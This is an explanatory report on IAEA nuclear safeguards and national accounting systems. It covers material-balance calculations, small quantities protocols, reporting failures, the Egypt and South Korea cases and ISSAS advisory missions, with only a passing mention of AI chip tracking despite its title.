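# IAEA help for weak national nuclear accounting systems, and what a small state would need to track AI chips, compute use and model weights

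## How a state accounts for its nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and record checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to verify that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a treaty that places all of the state's peaceful nuclear material under IAEA verification. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

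Each state must run its own State system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC), meaning the laws, records, measurements and inspections it uses to track and control that material. A safeguards authority, often the national nuclear regulator, runs the system, collects figures from everyone who holds material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors then check them. If the figures are missing or wrong, the inspectors have no reliable starting point, which is why the IAEA spends money on helping states whose systems are weak.

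### The duty to keep a national system

The duty comes from INFCIRC/153, the model text that the IAEA has used for comprehensive agreements since the early 1970s. Under paragraph 7 the state must establish and maintain an SSAC, and the IAEA must be able to verify what the state's system finds, using measurements and observations of its own. Paragraph 31 tells the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and to avoid duplicating its work. Paragraph 32 lists what the system should provide for:

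- measurements of the material that a site receives, produces, ships, loses and still has in stock, with an estimate of how accurate those measurements are;
- procedures for stocktaking, for comparing a sender's figures with a receiver's, and for evaluating material that nobody has measured;
- records and reports for each accounting area, a check that people follow the procedures, and a route for sending the reports to the IAEA.

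Besides a ledger, an SSAC needs a licence system, import controls, trained staff and a law that lets officials demand the figures. The IAEA's (2021) guidelines for its advisory missions divide a national system into six such areas for review.

This division of labour was deliberate. According to an IAEA account, the committee of states that drafted the model text in 1970 wanted a national organisation to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible. The work would also be hard to do any other way, because INFCIRC/153 limits inspectors' time, and for most of the year only the state is keeping records. A reactor can receive at most 50 days of one inspector's time a year (one sixth of an inspection year of 300 working days), and a site with very little material can receive at most one routine visit a year.

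The IAEA cannot simply accept that record, because the state has the best opportunity to divert material and the safeguards authority is usually part of its government. In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Cooley and Moran write that the IAEA has to assume a state authority would be complicit in any diversion the state undertook. They add that the IAEA had not yet worked out how to save effort by using an authority's own inspection records without weakening its verification.

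A good SSAC makes inspection cheaper and more conclusive, but does not replace it. Under paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153, how often and how thoroughly inspectors visit depends partly on how effective the state's system is. Under the same paragraph, inspectors should look at whether the system is independent of the plant operators, whether reports arrive promptly, and whether those reports agree with the IAEA's own measurements.

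### From the operator's ledger to Vienna

All accounting takes place within a material balance area. This is an area, inside or outside a nuclear plant, where it is possible to determine how much material crosses the boundary in each transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains how this works in practice. Most plants form a single area. A large reprocessing plant may need several, while a state can combine many small sites, such as hospitals and laboratories, into one. Operators report material that crosses the boundary, but not material that moves between rooms inside it.

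Take an imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel from low enriched uranium and does its stocktaking every 30 June.

*Opening inventory.* A state must send the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material within 30 days after the end of the month in which its agreement enters into force. The IAEA uses this report to build its own inventory for the country. For a plant that has been under safeguards for years, the opening inventory is the amount recorded at its last stocktake, say 500.0 kg of uranium.

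*Inventory changes.* On 10 March a delivery of nuclear material arrives from abroad. The operator enters it in the ledger batch by batch, with the date, the origin and the weight on the supplier's papers, and sends the entry to the safeguards authority. The authority checks the entry, puts it into the format agreed with the IAEA and sends the IAEA an inventory change report. It must do so within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened, in this case by 30 April. Shipments of finished fuel go through the same steps.

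The operator also weighs and samples the delivery. If the supplier declared 120.3 kg and the plant measures 120.0 kg, the declared quantity minus the measured quantity, 0.3 kg, is called the shipper-receiver difference. The operator books the supplier's figure first and then reports the difference as a separate adjustment, so that the IAEA's books agree with the plant's. IAEA staff in Vienna match each receipt against the shipment that the sending state reported, and twice a year they tell states what did not match. This checks one state's books against another's, at least for imports and exports.

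*Physical inventory.* On 30 June the operator counts, weighs and samples everything in the area and lists it by batch.

*Balance.* The operator compares the stocktake result with the amount expected from the ledger. Within 30 days of the stocktake, the authority sends the IAEA this comparison, called the material balance report, and the full list of batches.

IAEA inspectors come during the stocktake or soon after. They compare the plant's ledger with its operating records and the state's reports. They also count items, take their own measurements and samples, and check the seals they left on earlier visits. The IAEA then states how much material is unaccounted for in each area over the period, and how accurate that figure is.

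The authority, in the middle of this chain, can forward whatever the operators send or audit it first. Cooley and Moran argue that a national inspection is most valuable before the figures leave the country, when there is still time to correct them. Some authorities have failed even to forward the figures properly, reporting late, incompletely or not at all. The state also has a clerical burden, because it must keep its records for at least five years and normally has to report in English, French, Russian or Spanish.

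An on-time report of an inventory change on 1 March may not reach the IAEA until 30 April, 60 days later. The IAEA estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, while starting from low enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. Monthly reports alone therefore cannot give timely warning for the most sensitive material, so the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and extra inspections between stocktakes.

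### The material balance

The calculation at the end of the period is short. The glossary gives it as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where MUF is material unaccounted for, PB is the stock at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out and PE is the stock found at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present if the records are right.

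Suppose the plant began with 500.0 kg, received 120.0 kg and shipped 110.0 kg. The books predict 510.0 kg. The stocktake finds 509.4 kg, so

MUF = (500.0 + 120.0 − 110.0) − 509.4 = 0.6 kg.

The 0.6 kg shortfall does not by itself show that anyone has taken uranium. Every term in the formula depends on scales, samples and laboratory analyses, all of which have errors. Some uranium also clings to pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it. If these errors combine to an uncertainty of 0.4 kg (one standard deviation), the shortfall is 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors also follow the usual bell curve, a plant that had lost nothing would still find a shortfall at least this large about once in fifteen stocktakes. That is enough reason to recheck the weighing records, but far too little evidence to accuse anyone. The IAEA's handbook likewise says that material unaccounted for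 does not in itself indicate diversion, but is an estimate of how much might have been available for diversion. The figure can also be negative, when the plant finds more uranium than its books predict.

The assumed uncertainty of 0.4 kg is optimistic. The IAEA's glossary gives 0.3% as the expected uncertainty for closing a balance at a uranium fuel plant. On about 500 kg, that would be 1.5 kg, and a shortfall of 0.6 kg would be indistinguishable from measurement error.

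How much a shortfall matters also depends on the material. The IAEA judges this against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For low enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and for depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment, it is 20 tonnes. These are planning figures that allow for losses in manufacture. Writers often mistake them for the minimum amount a bomb needs, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. If the missing 0.6 kg were plutonium, it would be 7.5% of a significant quantity. If it were uranium enriched to 4%, it would contain 0.024 kg of uranium-235, about one three-thousandth of a significant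 quantity.

Losses are harder to detect at larger plants. The glossary's expected uncertainty for a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1%, so a plant that balances 800 kg of plutonium has an uncertainty of 8 kg, a full significant quantity. Someone inside such a plant could remove material slowly enough for measurement error to hide the loss. In its accounting, the IAEA addresses this by adding up the results of successive periods. If the fuel plant came up 0.6 kg short four times in a row, the total would be 2.4 kg. If the four errors were independent, the combined uncertainty would be only 0.8 kg (0.4 kg times the square root of four), and the total would be three standard deviations from zero, which is hard to attribute to chance. A real analyst would be more careful because the errors are not fully independent. For example, a scale that reads slightly high on incoming drums would produce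 the same steady shortfall without any theft.

### Material that inspectors count

All of this concerns bulk material (powder, liquid, gas or loose pellets), which has to be measured. Much nuclear material instead comes as intact items that an inspector can identify individually, such as a sealed fuel assembly with a serial number or a block of depleted uranium that shields a radiation source. The same formula applies to items, but an area that holds only items should have a MUF of exactly zero. If the ledger lists twelve shielded containers and the inspector finds eleven, measurement error can't explain the difference. Someone has to find out whether a container is missing or an entry is wrong.

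The explanation is probably usually mundane, such as that a company sold the container, a scrap dealer took it, or a clerk entered it twice, but the state has to provide it. Item accounting needs people who record every sale, move and disposal when it happens, and who occasionally check the items in person. It needs no laboratory and hardly any statistics. The same would be true of a register of any other goods with serial numbers, including AI chips.

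Counting items can fail to reveal missing material. The glossary's list of concealment methods includes replacing real items with dummies and borrowing items from another site for the length of an inspection. Inspectors therefore check the identity of items as well as their number, and measure some to confirm that their contents match their labels.

### What a small state holds

A state with no reactor or fuel plant can still have nuclear material in many places. Depleted uranium is very dense, so manufacturers use it as shielding in some hospital radiotherapy machines and in the industrial radiography cameras used to check welds. University laboratories keep bottles of uranium and thorium compounds, and some own an old neutron source that contains plutonium. The safeguards term for such a site is "location outside facilities", which means a place that customarily uses one effective kilogram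 of nuclear material or less.

The effective kilogram is a unit that weights nuclear material by how useful it would be for a weapon. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts at its weight times the square of its enrichment (as a fraction). Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, and ordinary depleted uranium at one twenty-thousandth. The table applies these rules to an invented but plausible inventory.

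| Holding | Where | How to account for it | Effective kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 radiography cameras, each with 15 kg of depleted uranium | Weld-inspection firms | Count by serial number | 0.009 |
| Radiotherapy shielding, 200 kg of depleted uranium | Hospital | Count by serial number | 0.010 |
| Uranium compounds, 5 kg of natural uranium | University laboratory | Count bottles, weigh contents | 0.0005 |
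| Neutron source, 80 g of plutonium | University laboratory | Count by serial number | 0.080 |

The total is about a tenth of an effective kilogram, and one plutonium source, small enough to hold in a hand, makes up four fifths of it. Almost everything on the list is an item. The difficulty for such a state is knowing that the twelve cameras exist, which firms own them and whether one of those firms has closed since the last count. The state may have few people available to find out. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2016) is written for officials who, as the IAEA recognises, often also handle radiation safety and security.

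### Small quantities protocols and the additional protocol

The IAEA offers states like this a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends many of the agreement's reporting and inspection procedures. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) describes the protocol's purpose as keeping the burden on the state small while the IAEA's conclusions about that state remain sound. To qualify, a state must stay below limits that include one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium together (with a weighting for enrichment), ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. The invented state above is far below these limits.

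The original text, published in 1974, served the first half of that purpose much better than the second. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body of member states, judged the original text a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised version that suspends fewer duties.

| | Original text | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report of all nuclear material | Not required | Required |
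| Yearly report on imports and exports | Required | Required |
| Design information about a new facility | Before nuclear material enters it | Early, from the decision to build |
| IAEA inspections | State need not accept them | State must allow them |
| Open to a state that has decided to build a facility | Yes, until nuclear material enters it | No |

Under the original text, the IAEA receives no declared inventory and has no right to inspect what the state holds. In mid-2025, 86 states had the revised text in force and 13 still had the original. The IAEA reported that it could no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for those 13. This means that it lacks evidence about them, and does not imply that they have done anything wrong.

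Neither version of the protocol releases a state from having an SSAC. Both suspend procedures in Part II of the agreement, but the duty to establish and maintain a national system is in Part I. The revised text gives that duty practical effect because it requires an initial report, which a state cannot complete accurately until someone has listed the nuclear material held by its hospitals, universities and weld inspectors.

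Even a carefully kept material balance can detect losses only from material entered in the books, so a state that never declared a stock of uranium could close every balance at zero. The IAEA's main legal tool against undeclared material is the additional protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it gives the IAEA wider access to sites and more information, including about its nuclear plans and its trade in nuclear equipment, so that inspectors can look for activities missing from the accounts. By mid-2025, 138 states had an additional protocol in force alongside a comprehensive agreement. Only these states can receive what the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. A small safeguards authority under the protocol also has to prepare a second set of declarations, on subjects well outside its ledger of cameras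 and bottles.

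## States that reported late, incompletely or not at all

Some states have never set up the national accounting system that their safeguards agreement requires, according to the IAEA's annual report to the Board of Governors. The public normally sees only the report's opening statement and the background to it, while the detailed figures on late reports and poor measurements are restricted to member states. But the full *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is available on the blog Arms Control Law, and it shows how common these problems were in a year when 175 states were under comprehensive safeguards.

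The IAEA says that existing safeguards authorities may lack legal power, independence from the operators they supervise, resources or technical ability. It does not count the states with each defect, but it gives rough shares for two related problems. In about a quarter of states, nuclear law did not cover everything that safeguards require, and ten of those states had at least one nuclear facility, such as a reactor or a fuel plant. Of the 94 states with a small quantities protocol in operation, a quarter (about two dozen) had no responsive contact for safeguards, so the IAEA could not easily ask them why a report was missing.

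### How each defect damages the accounts

The IAEA does not trace each defect through to a wrong figure, but the accounting steps make the connection fairly easy to work out.

An authority without enough legal power learns only what holders choose to tell it. Suppose a country's law requires a licence for radioactive sources but does not cover the depleted uranium that shields them. A weld-inspection firm could report the source in each of its cameras correctly and on time, yet leave out 15 kg of uranium per camera. The authority would send the IAEA an incomplete inventory even though no one had lied. An official who noticed the gap could ask the firm for the missing weights, but could do little if it refused. IAEA inspectors would also lose time, because an authority with no right to enter a private workshop cannot promise them entry.

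Lack of independence is harder to see from outside. In a small state, the only people who know how to handle uranium may work at the one institute that has any. If the national accounting officer reports to that institute's director, she is checking her own employer's figures, and a missing bottle would embarrass the person who decides her promotion. She may still do the job honestly, but the IAEA can't tell from a clean record whether she was honest or negligent, so it has to do more of the checking itself.

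A shortage of staff or money mostly causes delay. If a delivery of nuclear material arrives on 10 March and the only trained officer leaves in April, there may be nobody to send the inventory change report due by 30 April. The exporting state has meanwhile reported its shipment, but the IAEA has no receipt to match it with. The IAEA then has to write to the importing state, perhaps several times, to find out whether the material is missing or only the report.

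The IAEA reported that in 20 states with at least one facility, the authority had limited ability to validate operators' figures independently before sending them to the agency. Measurements of bulk material generally met international standards, but at 21 material balance areas the IAEA found signs of biased instruments, poor measurement or poor bookkeeping, and results such as material unaccounted for that were too large to attribute to random error.

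At the imaginary fuel plant, a scale that read 0.5% too high on incoming drums would explain the whole 0.6 kg shortfall. An authority with its own calibrated test weights could find the error in an afternoon, while one that only forwards the figures would pass it on every year. Once people expect a 0.6 kg shortfall, they may also blame the scale for a real loss of that size. The IAEA found no indication of diversion at any of the 21 areas, but it could have been more confident of that with better measurements.

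### What was late in 2019

States did better at submitting their basic nuclear accounts than their declarations under the additional protocol. Five states with the revised small quantities protocol owed their initial inventory report in 2019. Four delivered it, and two others sent reports that had been due in earlier years. Among states without a small quantities protocol, which usually have more material, the number that failed to send all their accounting reports had fallen for three years in a row. A quarter of the outstanding inventory lists and material balance reports still concerned locations outside facilities, such as hospitals and laboratories, a high share for the amount of material they hold.

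The IAEA had a larger backlog of additional-protocol declarations:

| Additional-protocol declarations in 2019 | States |
|---|---|
| Submitted a declaration | 113 |
| Submitted nothing during the year | 23 |
| – had submitted in an earlier year | 7 |
| – had never submitted | 16 |
| Submitted with significant delay | 18 |
| – had also been late before | 10 |

Of the 23 states that sent nothing, 21 had a small quantities protocol in operation, so most of them had little or no nuclear material. Much of such a country's declaration may only confirm that it has nothing to declare, but someone still has to ask the universities, mining companies and trade ministry, and then sign the declaration. Five of the states that reported late had at least one nuclear facility, so small size does not explain every failure to report on time.

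In every year from 2013 to 2019, more than 30% of the states with an additional protocol had trouble with their declarations, and the problem persisted in more than half of those states. A one-off delay might come from an illness or a change of government, but when the same states are late year after year, it is more likely because nobody has the task as a regular part of their job.

### The 19 states with no first report

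A missing first report does more damage than a late update, because without an initial inventory report the IAEA has no opening stock for its material balance, and later lists of imports and exports cannot supply it. The first declaration under an additional protocol likewise gives the IAEA a baseline to compare with trade records, satellite images and scientific papers.

In 2019 the IAEA counted 19 states that had not yet sent one or the other document. It does not name them. At the end of the year, 16 states still owed their first additional-protocol declaration, so most of the 19 must have been missing that declaration, and some may have owed both documents.

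Under the IAEA's plan, staff identified the main causes of each state's reporting problem, designed assistance to suit that state's authority, and then monitored progress. By the time the IAEA wrote the report, one of the 19 states had delivered its first additional-protocol declaration and another had delivered its initial inventory report. Two deliveries in less than a year is a slow start, though it is hard to judge such a plan so early. A state that has to pass a law before it can demand figures from a private firm will need longer than that.

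The IAEA planned to extend the initiative in 2020 to states that had at least one nuclear facility and expressed an interest in taking part. It expected to fund this mainly through voluntary (extrabudgetary) contributions from member states. This plan led to COMPASS, the multi-year assistance programme that the IAEA launched that year.

Starting with countries that have facilities leaves out most of the states that were not reporting, though it makes sense if the aim is to protect the most material. At least 14 of the 16 states that had never sent an additional-protocol declaration had a small quantities protocol, and a state with a facility cannot have the revised version of that protocol. A state must also express an interest in help, which a country with no responsive contact is unlikely to do, even if it needs help more than the others.

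### Access, visas and customs

Inspectors also lost time to problems that had little to do with bookkeeping. A government has to approve each inspector by name before that person can work in the country. In 2019 about a fifth of states restricted or significantly delayed these approvals, and about a tenth caused visa problems. Customs difficulties affected 14% of the IAEA's equipment shipments to places outside the European Union, particularly in five states. Five states failed to provide timely access, equipment or services for planned inspection work, and facilities in five states told the IAEA too late about changes to their operating schedules.

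Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared facilities. Their authorities said those areas held no nuclear material, but the IAEA wanted access to confirm this. During the year, it resolved one of the three cases and made significant progress on the other two.

Some of these failures look more like choices than signs of weak capacity. A government that accepts only a few inspectors has staff who can review the list of proposed names, and some states refused arrangements for sending safeguards data to IAEA headquarters. Customs delays are more ambiguous, since a clerk who has never seen a gamma-ray detector may hold one for weeks in good faith. A missing declaration is probably a capacity problem if the country's authority has no staff, but that explanation is less convincing if the country has a reactor and a large research institute.

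The IAEA did not sort its cases in this way. In 2019 it found no indication of a proliferation concern behind these issues, meaning no sign that they served a weapons effort. That is good evidence against reading a late report as a cover-up, but weaker evidence about the states that had reported least, because missing reports leave the IAEA with less information to judge by. The IAEA had to make an additional effort with 21 states to get the clarification or support it needed to resolve its questions.

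A shortage of money makes the delays worse. In the years before 2019, the number of facilities and the amount of material under safeguards grew faster than the IAEA's resources. Time that its staff spend trying to get a visa or a missing list leaves less for other work.

In its Safeguards Statement for 2023, the IAEA (2024) repeated the list of defects almost word for word. Some states still had no SSAC, and some authorities still lacked legal power, independence, resources or technical ability. The statement includes no counts of states with these defects, so it is unclear whether fewer countries were struggling than in 2019.

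### The states that kept the original protocol

A different group of states sent the IAEA very little because they still had the original small quantities protocol, which allowed this. In 2005 the Board asked such states to amend or give up their protocols, but 32 of them had done neither by 2019.

| Date | States with the original text in operation |
|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 35 |
| End of 2019 | 32 |
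| End of 2022 | 22 |
| End of 2023 | 21 |
| End of 2024 | 15 |
| 30 June 2025 | 13 |
| End of 2025 | 11 |

For years the IAEA nevertheless concluded that declared nuclear material in these countries had remained in peaceful activities. Its conclusion for 2019 covered Barbados, Bhutan and Yemen, among others, none of which had been obliged to declare what it held. The conclusion was true in a narrow sense, but readers learned very little from it and could easily mistake it for the result of an inspection.

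In its statement for 2023, the IAEA announced that it would stop drawing conclusions for states with the original text. It cited the limits that the original text puts on its powers and the time since the Board's decision. The statement for 2024 was the first to apply this change, according to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). For that year, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 were the states with the original text.

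One of those 15 states had an additional protocol in force. Eliminating the others using the IAEA's lists leaves Kyrgyzstan. An additional protocol evidently does not make up for the lack of a duty to declare an opening inventory. Kyrgyzstan amended its small quantities protocol in 2025, as did Grenada, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia. That left 11 states, and the IAEA drew conclusions for the other 179, according to the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

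The decision to withhold conclusions probably helped persuade governments to act, though the numbers don't show by how much. The number of states yet to act fell by only one in 2023, then by six in 2024 and four in 2025, which fits that explanation. But it had also fallen by ten in the three years before 2023, when no state was losing its conclusion. Of the six states that acted in 2024, Bolivia, Fiji and Sierra Leone did so in the first half of the year, around or before the June publication of the statement announcing the change. They may have been responding to the Director General's repeated appeals, or to a general expectation that the IAEA would become stricter.

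For the remaining states, the consequences are mostly reputational. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the Board in June 2026, noted the missing conclusions "with concern" and urged those governments to update or rescind their protocols. That may put little pressure on a country with no nuclear industry and no plans for one.

Amending the protocol takes only an exchange of letters with the IAEA. Producing the initial inventory report that follows is harder. A government that amends its protocol without building an SSAC will go from not having to report to being late. The falling count in the table therefore shows legal progress, but it is weaker evidence that states have the accounts they need to report.

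### Egypt and South Korea

Two older cases show that even states with substantial nuclear institutes can leave material out of the accounts for years.

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a government laboratory, had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It disclosed this with its first declarations under its additional protocol, which had entered into force that February. The IAEA Director General's report to the Board in November 2004 also covered a plutonium separation experiment in the early 1980s and the production of about 150 kg of undeclared natural uranium metal.

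The sensitive quantities were tiny. The laser experiments produced about 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of about 10%, containing roughly 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is more than three million times larger. The separated plutonium came to less than a gram, under one eight-thousandth of a significant quantity. The Director General still called the nature of the work, and the failure to report it, a matter of serious concern. He found no indication that the experiments had continued.

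South Korea's government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge or authorisation. If so, the authority could not have reported the experiments, because the institute had not told it about them. The national centre that provided technical support for safeguards was part of the same institute at the time, and the IAEA's point about independence applies to this kind of arrangement. It does not follow that the centre's staff knew about the lasers, or that a separate agency would have found them. But the case shows why a national authority needs both the right to question a state laboratory and a reason to use that right. The additional protocol supplied a reason by obliging the government to ask its institutes about research that ordinary accounting reports do not cover.

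Egypt's case began when IAEA staff noticed that researchers at the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the country's main nuclear laboratories, had published papers on experiments that Egypt had not reported. In February 2005 the Director General told the Board that the initial inventory Egypt filed after its agreement entered into force in 1982 had left out material including about 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in making uranium metal), about 3 kg of uranium metal and some 9.5 kg of thorium compounds. Egypt had also failed to report experiments between 1990 and 2003 that irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium in research reactors. The Director General described the repeated failures to report as a matter of concern, despite the small amounts involved.

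The Egyptian scientists had published their results, so secrecy does not explain the case very well. Egyptian officials attributed the reporting failures to a different understanding of what the agreement required. That may explain why a laboratory left an experiment out of its reports, but the omission lasted more than twenty years, which suggests that nobody was comparing the laboratories' publications and storerooms with the national ledger either. The list of missing material does not show whether the accounting officials lacked the power to make that comparison or had it and did not use it.

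The material balance could not reveal undeclared material in South Korea or Egypt, so the IAEA needed information from outside the accounts. It got this from a new set of declarations by South Korea and from a literature search on Egypt. By 2019 the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material in South Korea remained in peaceful activities. For Egypt, which had no additional protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material, and its conclusion for 2023 was the same.

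## How an IAEA advisory mission examines a national system

When a state's report arrives late or not at all, the IAEA often can't tell from Vienna whether the country lacks a law, a trained officer or the will to question its own laboratories. Since 2004, the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) has helped governments find out by sending a small team of IAEA staff and outside experts to review a country's accounting system and recommend improvements. Missions are voluntary, and any state with a safeguards agreement may request one, even if the state has almost no nuclear material.

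The IAEA published the current guidelines for these missions in October 2021, replacing a 2005 edition. Under both, a team judges whether the country's laws and procedures are adequate and how well they work in practice. It also looks for ways closer cooperation with the IAEA would make safeguards more effective or less laborious.

### From request to report

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 12 months before the mission | The government sends its request |
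| 6 to 9 months before | IAEA staff hold a preparatory meeting in the country |
| At least 2 months before | The safeguards authority sends its documents and self-assessment |
| Mission, 3 to 7 working days | Four to seven experts work in the country and present their findings at an exit meeting |
| Within about 1 month after | The team sends the authority a draft report |
| Within 3 months after | The IAEA issues the final report, with an action plan |
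| Typically 2 to 4 years after | A follow-up mission, if the state asks for one |

The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each mission. The IAEA then appoints a coordinator, usually from its safeguards training section, and a team leader. These two normally hold a preparatory meeting of two or three days at the authority's headquarters. There they agree with their hosts on what the team will review, which sites it will visit and which information must stay confidential. The IAEA or the host may pay for the whole mission, or they may share the cost. A state with very little nuclear material can ask the team to cover nuclear security as well, which may be better value than a mission on safeguards alone.

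In the months between that meeting and the mission, the authority has to collect its laws, organisation charts, inspection procedures, training records and a typical licence, and have them translated into English. Since 2021 it has also had to assess itself. For each review area, it describes how it meets the IAEA's conditions, typically in three or four pages. It also lists the gaps it has found and explains what it is doing about each one, including the budget and staff it has committed.

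For the six areas at state level, that comes to about twenty pages. This is a lot of work for an authority with two or three people, and the IAEA offers a seminar to help. It may also be the most useful part of the exercise, because officials can find gaps before the experts arrive, for example when they can't find the legal basis for entering a private workshop.

A self-assessment can't reveal what the authority itself doesn't know. If the authority believes the country has nine radiography cameras when it has twelve, its self-assessment will cover only nine. The IAEA's *ISSAS guidelines* (2005) provided for a separate check. Before leaving Vienna, the team was to meet the IAEA officer responsible for the country, who would describe any failures to meet safeguards obligations, and a colleague who knew how good and how punctual the country's reports were. The 2021 guidelines no longer describe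 such a meeting, but they still require the team to take full account of safeguards implementation issues when it prepares.

During the visit, the experts read documents, interview staff at the authority and at selected sites, and watch people work. The IAEA expects this observation to take up a substantial part of their time. The experts may return to the documents or ask for another interview if what they learn is inconsistent. The report does not attribute opinions to individuals, so a junior accountant can admit that nobody has checked a hospital for years, although in an authority with three employees her director may still guess who said it.

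The team gives the authority a copy of its presentations before the exit meeting, where officials can comment on the findings. Officials can also respond to the draft report, but only to correct facts. For example, if the team recommends separating the authority from the national reactor institute, the government can't negotiate its removal from the report. The 2005 guidelines let the authority comment on the draft without limiting it to factual corrections.

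### The six review areas

For each area, the IAEA sets out the conditions a state should meet, the documents a reviewer should see and some sample questions. It warns reviewers not to use the questions as a yes-or-no checklist. The gaps described below are invented examples, not findings from any mission. They are set in the imaginary small state from earlier, which has twelve radiography cameras, uranium shielding in its hospital and a plutonium neutron source in its university.

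*Law and regulation.* Reviewers ask whether the authority may enter and inspect any nuclear facility or related establishment at any time. Suppose three of the cameras are in a commercial warehouse, and the country's radiation law gives officials access to hospitals and laboratories but does not mention warehouses. The warehouse owner can then refuse to let anyone count them. Reviewers also ask how the law guarantees the authority's independence from the organisations it licenses, and whether its budget has kept up with inflation.

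Accounting and reporting is by far the longest area, with twelve topics ranging from the choice of material balance areas to the calibration of instruments. Most of them matter much more to a fuel plant than to a state that holds only items. But the question of which regulation specifies when accounting for nuclear material begins applies to every state. If no regulation does, an importer could leave a camera in its storeroom for a year, and the authority would hear of it only when a customer started using it.

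Many of the other questions in this area are about whether a rule exists and which document contains it. A government could answer most of them well by adopting the IAEA's model regulation almost word for word, even if nobody had counted the cameras. A reviewer needs site visits to discover that.

*Export and import controls.* The reviewer asks the state to describe the arrangements between its safeguards authority and the body that licenses imports and exports. In the imaginary state, the trade ministry might license the cameras as industrial equipment and never send the safeguards authority a copy of the license. The national ledger would then be wrong even though both offices had followed their own rules.

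*Information system.* The authority should record the type, amount and location of all nuclear material, and who is responsible for it. A reviewer might find that the ledger lists 200 kg of depleted uranium at the hospital, under the name of a physicist who retired five years ago. If nobody there now knows that the shielding is uranium, the hospital could sell it for scrap when it replaces the radiotherapy machine.

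*National inspections and help for IAEA inspectors.* One sample question is what the authority can do to a licence holder who breaks the rules, such as send a warning letter, impose a fine or withdraw the licence. An authority has inspections but no enforcement if, for example, its official visits a weld-inspection firm every year, notes each time that the same camera is missing, and only files the note. The team also checks how IAEA inspectors get access to the country's sites. Without a standing procedure, someone may have to ask a minister for a new letter before every visit.

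*Resources, recruitment and training.* The reviewer asks how the state trains the people responsible for nuclear accounting. A weak answer would be that one officer once attended a course in Vienna, because the state would lose that knowledge when she left. The IAEA also includes a question here about getting equipment through customs quickly. Customs delays take up inspectors' time.

A second part of the review covers individual facilities and locations outside facilities. At the university, the team would ask who is in charge of safeguards and whom that person reports to. It would also check whether the university passes on changes quickly enough, since the IAEA should hear about them within 30 days. The state chooses which sites the team reviews, so a government could offer its best-run laboratory to get a flattering report, though it would be wiser to offer its worst-run one if it wants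 help.

### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

The guidelines give the team three kinds of finding to write, with different standards for each.

A *recommendation* is advice on improving an area that the team has evaluated and discussed with the state. It should be specific and realistic, and it must be based on one of the IAEA's main reference documents, which include the state's own safeguards agreement and the model regulation. In the imaginary state, the team might recommend that the government amend the radiation law so that the authority can enter any premises with nuclear material.

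A *suggestion* can rest on less authoritative guidance or on the team's experience. It may accompany a recommendation or stand alone. The experts might suggest, for example, that customs officers send the authority a monthly list of imported radiography equipment, because this has worked in one expert's home country.

A *good practice* is an outstanding arrangement that goes beyond the state's obligations and the IAEA's guidance, and that other states could copy. Reporting on time would not qualify, but the university's system could if it linked a barcode on every bottle of uranium compound to the national ledger.

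The difference between a recommendation and a suggestion matters to officials who have to defend the report at home. A minister can dismiss a suggestion as one foreigner's preference, but a recommendation refers to a document, sometimes one the government has signed. Neither is binding, and ignoring a recommendation does not in itself breach a state's safeguards agreement, though the gap that prompted the recommendation may.

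### Why a mission is not an inspection

Unlike IAEA inspectors, an ISSAS team comes only by invitation. It offers advice after examining how the state produces its figures, but it does not set out to verify that the uranium in the ledger is there.

This also affects how far the visitors may doubt what they hear. Bayer, writing about IPPAS, the IAEA's similar advisory service for the physical protection of nuclear material, says that team members should accept the host's information at face value, and contrasts this with the relationship between a national inspector and a plant operator. ISSAS reviewers can be slightly more sceptical, because under the guidelines they may use interviews to confirm or refute what they have observed. They still depend on a cooperative host. A mission to South Korea in 2001 would probably not have uncovered the previous year's laser experiments if the scientists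 had kept quiet about them. But it could have questioned the safeguards centre's place inside their institute, since the IAEA's conditions require the authority to be legally and administratively separate from bodies that operate or promote nuclear installations.

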